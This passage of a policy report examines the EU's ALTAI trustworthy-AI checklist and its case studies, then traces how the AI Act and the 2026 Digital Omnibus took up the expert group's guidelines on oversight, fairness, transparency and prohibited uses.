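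Another question is "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" Imagine that 200 men and 200 women apply, and that 100 of the men and 50 of the women are qualified. The software selects 80 of the qualified men, 40 of the qualified women and nobody else. Qualified men and women have the same 80 percent chance of selection, so the software is fair by one common definition. But it selects 40 percent of all men and only 20 percent of all women, so it fails a definition that requires equal selection rates. The company could consider both definitions, choose the one its software already satisfies, and truthfully answer "yes". ALTAI also asks whether the company consulted the affected communities about the right definition, which would make such a choice harder to defend.

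The accountability section contains the question "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?" A "yes" should mean that the company has kept enough records for an outsider to examine the software, but not that anyone has done so or that the company would publish an unfavourable result.

Finally, the list asks whether systems that can harm individuals have "redress by design mechanisms". The company can answer "yes" if it has set up a way for rejected applicants to complain and get a decision corrected. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain, and the answer doesn't show whether anyone has ever had a decision corrected.

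A "no" to a question on the assessment list is often more useful than a "yes", because it identifies something the company has not done. The list can therefore help a team that wants to find its own mistakes, but it gives a rejected job applicant almost no protection if the team isn't looking for mistakes. Under the White Paper's proposals, a recruitment tool would always have been high-risk, and somebody would have had to check it against mandatory requirements before it went on sale.

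ALTAI is also weaker than the guidelines on trade-offs. It repeats most of their advice but omits the instruction not to proceed when no acceptable trade-off exists.

### Studies of ALTAI in use

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed test of ALTAI. It applied the list to SMIRK, a research prototype that automatically brakes a car when its radar and camera detect a pedestrian. Two of the eight authors drafted the answers, two revised them with particular attention to ethics, and four from industry checked the result. To make the exercise realistic, the team invented a supplier, "Company X", that was developing the system for a car manufacturer.

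They found most of the list applicable. The exceptions were mainly questions about direct contact with users, since a braking system communicates with the rest of the car and the manufacturer designs what the driver sees. Other questions exposed problems that a supplier cannot solve alone. For example, the car should show when SMIRK can intervene, perhaps with a dashboard light, so that drivers don't rely on it too much, but the manufacturer has to make that decision. The researchers also criticised ALTAI for asking a company to define fairness without proposing any definitions.

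Borg and colleagues recommended different versions of the list for different stages of development, adaptations for individual industries, and a clearer structure with less repetition. They thought much of the accountability section duplicated questions on safety and transparency, even though the expert group had tried to remove overlaps after the pilot.

Their study shows that engineers can answer the questions, but it is weak evidence that the answers improve a product. The authors were assessing their own prototype, and many of Company X's good practices, such as fairness training for all employees, existed only on paper. Because ALTAI lets users leave out questions, they were also able to set aside the entire requirement on societal and environmental well-being by declaring all its questions inapplicable. Yet one planned version of SMIRK would retrain its neural network every night in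 each car, and ALTAI includes a specific question about energy use.

A more recent case is AgeX, software that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports the developers' self-assessment. The lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. The developers responded to the first by adding a disclaimer to the software affirming their "respect for human autonomy", and to the second by writing in general terms about the need to assess and reduce environmental effects. They decided that the other five areas needed no changes. The self-assessment found a weakness in human agency and oversight, but the disclaimer gives users no new way to question or override an age estimate.

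According to *E-LENS* (2025), which draws on an earlier review, ALTAI lacks actionable recommendations for industry and ignores how much experience an organisation already has with AI ethics. The web tool does produce recommendations, so the complaint must be about their usefulness. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, observed that earlier research had focused on specific areas of application. Case studies like those on SMIRK and AgeX can reveal awkward questions, but neither compares a team that used ALTAI with one that did not.

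### Uptake

Because ALTAI results are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell how many organisations have completed the list or what they changed afterwards. The questions are easier to trace. *Resolving biases*, from the EU-funded PANELFIT project on data protection in research, turns ALTAI's question about a strategy against unfair bias into a box for organisations to tick. Its advice is stricter than ALTAI's, telling organisations not to deploy a model if they cannot remove its unfair bias.

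The questions may also have spread outside Europe. AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, includes a mechanism for flagging "issues related to bias, discrimination, or poor performance", in the version reproduced by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). ALTAI has almost exactly the same phrase, so borrowing is likely, although a shared source is possible.

Some researchers adapted the approach instead. *An Abbreviated Assessment List* (Dignum, Nieves and colleagues, 2021) offered a shorter list for developing and using AI responsibly. Dignum had been a member of the expert group. The developers of Z-Inspection adopted the group's definition of trustworthy AI, as *E-LENS* notes. Z-Inspection has outside specialists assess a system, which ALTAI does not require.

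In *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, Ideal-ist, a network that advises people seeking EU money for digital research, lists the checklist under developing and managing a proposal. This is evidence that applicants are encouraged to use ALTAI, but it does not show whether ethics reviewers hold them to their answers.

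## 2021 to 2026: what the AI Act took from the guidelines

The Commission proposed a binding law on AI on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, took more than three years to agree on and sign a final text, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and sets mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Chatbots and some other systems must be identified as AI, and the Act adds no new duties for most AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

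### Where the proposal came from

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, describes the requirements for high-risk systems as derived from the expert group's guidelines. This is direct evidence of influence, because the Commission drafted the proposal. But the Commission was also arguing that many careful companies already met such requirements, so it had a reason to stress how familiar they were. The memorandum opens with other origins: von der Leyen's promise of legislation, the White Paper, and requests from national leaders and the European Parliament, which in October 2020 had supplied its own draft of a regulation on ethical principles.

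In its impact assessment for the proposal, the European Commission dated the preparatory work to 2018, when it set up the expert group. Smuha (2025), however, writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the Commission planned no new regulation at that time. It changed course later, she writes, partly because the group had pointed out gaps in the law, and partly because civil society demanded binding rules and some companies wanted legal certainty. Her account fits the group's original task better, although the group's mandate did allow it to recommend new laws.

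Many articles of the Act also resemble the guidelines in content, but this is weaker evidence of influence because older EU laws contain similar rules. Smuha calls the Act product safety legislation "at heart". Its high-risk rules follow the EU's scheme for toys and medical devices, in which a manufacturer documents a product and shows that it meets certain requirements before selling it. Under Article 9, a provider (the company that develops and markets a system) must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". This wording is almost identical to a sentence in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, though it resembles the guidelines' instruction not to proceed without an acceptable trade-off. The assessment of fundamental rights in Article 27 has a precedent too, in the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, and organisations may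 reuse parts of one for the other.

The guidelines probably mattered most where product law offered no model, as with biased training data or the oversight of decisions about people. Smuha and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* that the proposal also sought to define "lawful AI", the component of trustworthiness on which the guidelines gave no guidance.

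### The seven requirements in the Act

In this table, "binding" means that the Act makes the main part of a requirement a legal duty, usually only for high-risk systems.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Provisions of the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14); assessment of fundamental rights by some deployers (Article 27) | Binding |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Binding |
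| Privacy and data governance | Quality of training and test data (Article 10); privacy left to data protection law | Partly binding |
| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13); disclosure of chatbots and synthetic content (Article 50); explanation of some decisions (Article 86) | Binding |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10); diverse teams and inclusive design in voluntary codes (Article 95) | Partly binding |
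| Societal and environmental well-being | Voluntary codes (Article 95) | Voluntary, with small exceptions |
| Accountability | Quality management with assigned responsibilities (Article 17); no general duty to have an outside audit | Partly binding |

ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b* compared the 2021 proposal with the guidelines and listed human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, and environmental and societal well-being as missing from the proposal's requirements. The final Act addresses some of these omissions. Article 86 lets a rejected loan applicant ask for the main elements of the decision and the role the AI system played in it. Under the guidelines, the applicant might get no reasons.

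The Act took least from what the guidelines said about environmental and societal well-being. Article 95 mentions energy-efficient design only as a possible subject for voluntary codes. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have to record how much energy a model consumes, but no article requires them to reduce it. The Act treats AI intended to influence elections as high-risk, but it has no comparable provision on people's social skills and relationships, which the guidelines also covered.

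Consulting the people affected by a system is voluntary too. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, but the Act doesn't require the employer to ask what they think. Recital 165 only encourages organisations to involve trade unions, consumer groups and others in designing systems.

The Act also keeps more self-assessment than the White Paper had suggested. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems may need a check by an outside body. ALLAI had asked for outside assessment of every high-risk system, but a company that makes recruitment software assesses its own product, as it would with ALTAI. Unlike ALTAI, the Act requires the company to keep a technical file, register the system in an EU database and answer to an authority that can inspect the file. Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15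 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

### From three forms of oversight to Article 14

Article 14 lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, without using the guidelines' three terms (human in the loop, on the loop and in command). The Digital Omnibus left the article's wording unchanged.

If a welfare office uses AI to assess claims, the Act treats the system as high-risk. The provider must design it so that officials can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its results correctly. Officials must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and halt the system safely. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

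Most of this corresponds to having a human on the loop. The Act keeps only part of human command. Officials can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and because the office is a public body, it has to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the software. The guidelines also called for oversight of the system's wider economic and social effects, which Article 14 doesn't require.

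Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, is the only use for which the Act requires people to confirm each result. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

An official in a welfare office who approves 200 rejections an hour may have every power listed in Article 14 and use none of them. The article requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could object, but the Act sets no minimum time per case. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) warn in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that a human's presence may increase trust even if that person has little effect on the outcome. They cite a Japanese study of AI-assisted nursing care plans, in which more people preferred the AI-assisted plan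 when told that a human remained involved in the decision.

### Parliament's principles for all AI

The experts wrote their guidelines for every AI system, whereas the Act's main requirements cover only high-risk ones. Parliament tried to narrow this difference in the amendments it adopted on 14 June 2023. According to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023), 499 members voted for them, 28 against and 93 abstained. The amendments, as published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), include an Article 4a with "general principles applicable to all AI systems".

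Everyone covered by the law would have had to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, which were the guidelines' seven requirements minus accountability. For high-risk systems, the specific articles of the Act would have put the principles into practice. For other systems, organisations could have applied them through codes and standards, "without creating new obligations". A regulator would therefore have had little to enforce. The more practical part of the article would have required the European standards bodies to treat the principles as objectives when they wrote technical standards for high-risk AI.

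The negotiators dropped Article 4a but kept much of its wording in Recital 27. The recital lists all seven requirements, describes them as "non-binding ethical principles" and defines six of them in nearly the same words as Parliament's article. It attributes these definitions to the expert group. Accountability, which Parliament had left out, is listed without a definition.

The legislators also wrote in Recital 7 that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. A court deciding what effective oversight means could therefore consult the guidelines, but it could not fine a company for ignoring them. Under Article 95, the Commission's AI Office and the member states must help organisations draw up voluntary codes of conduct, which may include elements of the guidelines. These codes should have clear objectives and indicators to measure progress, which ALTAI lacks.

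The Digital Omnibus inserted a different Article 4a into the Act in 2026. It allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The guidelines had left this conflict between fairness and privacy to each organisation's judgement. The 2024 version of the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, which excluded employers who merely used recruitment software. The new article includes those employers but doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

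### What happened to the contested uses

The Act treats each of the five critical concerns from the dispute over red lines differently.

The Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. The experts had included the same limit in their 2018 draft but removed it from the final guidelines. Parliament removed it from the proposal as well, and Article 5 of the final Act also covers companies. However, Article 5 prohibits a score only if it leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated context, unjustified or disproportionate. A landlord who rejected tenants because of their behaviour on a dating site would probably break the law. A bank could still score borrowers on their repayment history, though its software would be classed as high-risk.

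The Commission proposed banning the police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find victims, prevent attacks and pursue suspects. Parliament deleted the exceptions and extended the ban to everyone, including private companies. The final Act again limits the ban to law enforcement and restores a list of exceptions, which normally require prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The ban doesn't cover a shopping centre that uses face recognition to identify its visitors, but the centre must comply with data protection law and, in future, the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

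Article 5 also restricts predictive policing, the example that the guidelines left undecided. Police may not use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban covers only predictions about individuals, so police can still use software that forecasts burglaries by street.

The Act comes close to the guidelines on covert AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The duty does not apply where this is obvious, or to certain systems that police may lawfully use against crime. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the experts' support for a binding position on autonomous weapons had no effect on it.

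Long-term risks returned through the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal had no such rules, and Smuha attributes their addition largely to the spread of generative AI after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Recital 110's examples of these risks include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. These examples resemble the self-improving AI in the experts' 2018 draft, but the recital refers to international work on these risks and doesn't mention the guidelines. It also leaves out artificial consciousness. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that the group influenced these rules.

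The Act's newest prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It has no counterpart among the guidelines' critical concerns. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including this one.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues criticise the 2021 proposal because, in their reading, it treats an AI system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable. Deciding what is acceptable requires a value judgement, and the proposal left most such judgements to developers with an interest in selling the product. For example, a developer could accept that its software will wrongly accuse 2 percent of welfare claimants of fraud without having to ask the claimants, who might well disagree. Laux and colleagues argue that trustworthiness depends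 on continuing checks, communication and accountability, so a label awarded before sale cannot establish it.

They also doubt that the law can create trust. They reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector, and none of the empirical studies they analysed had tested EU citizens. They note that the language of acceptable risk is absent from the White Paper but central to the guidelines, which suggests that the Act may have inherited the problem from the expert group. The medical devices regulation is a more likely source for Article 9.

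Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, read the Act more favourably. In their view, trust in an AI system depends on the whole arrangement of rules, authorities and organisations around it. People cannot examine every system themselves, so they rely on the Act's requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness", much as patients rely on a hospital's procedures. They do not expect the usual proxies to be adequate when companies test AI under real-world conditions.

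This is a good answer to the complaint that experts make the judgements, provided that somebody independent checks their work. Nobody has to do so before recruitment software goes on sale. The final Act meets part of the objection, because providers must manage risks throughout a system's life and people can complain to an authority. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute defends acceptability as a standard. It finds Parliament's test of what is "reasonably" acceptable more compatible with promoting trustworthy AI at a proportionate cost than a duty to reduce risks "as far as possible".

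### The delay and the missing standards

The official text of the EU's Digital Omnibus dates Parliament's vote to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. The European Parliament (2026) also gives 16 June in its record of the vote, but its briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, dates the adoption to 29 May. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms.

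The high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first date is 16 months later than originally planned and the second a year later. Recruitment software already on the market by December 2027 can stay on sale to private employers without meeting the requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

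Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. That description largely fits the core requirements, since Articles 9 and 12 to 15 kept their wording. But the Omnibus weakened one duty that reached beyond high-risk AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

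The legislators justified the delay partly by the lack of harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into detailed technical instructions. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, the subject of Article 17. The standards for data, human oversight and the other requirements in Articles 9 to 15 were still in development.
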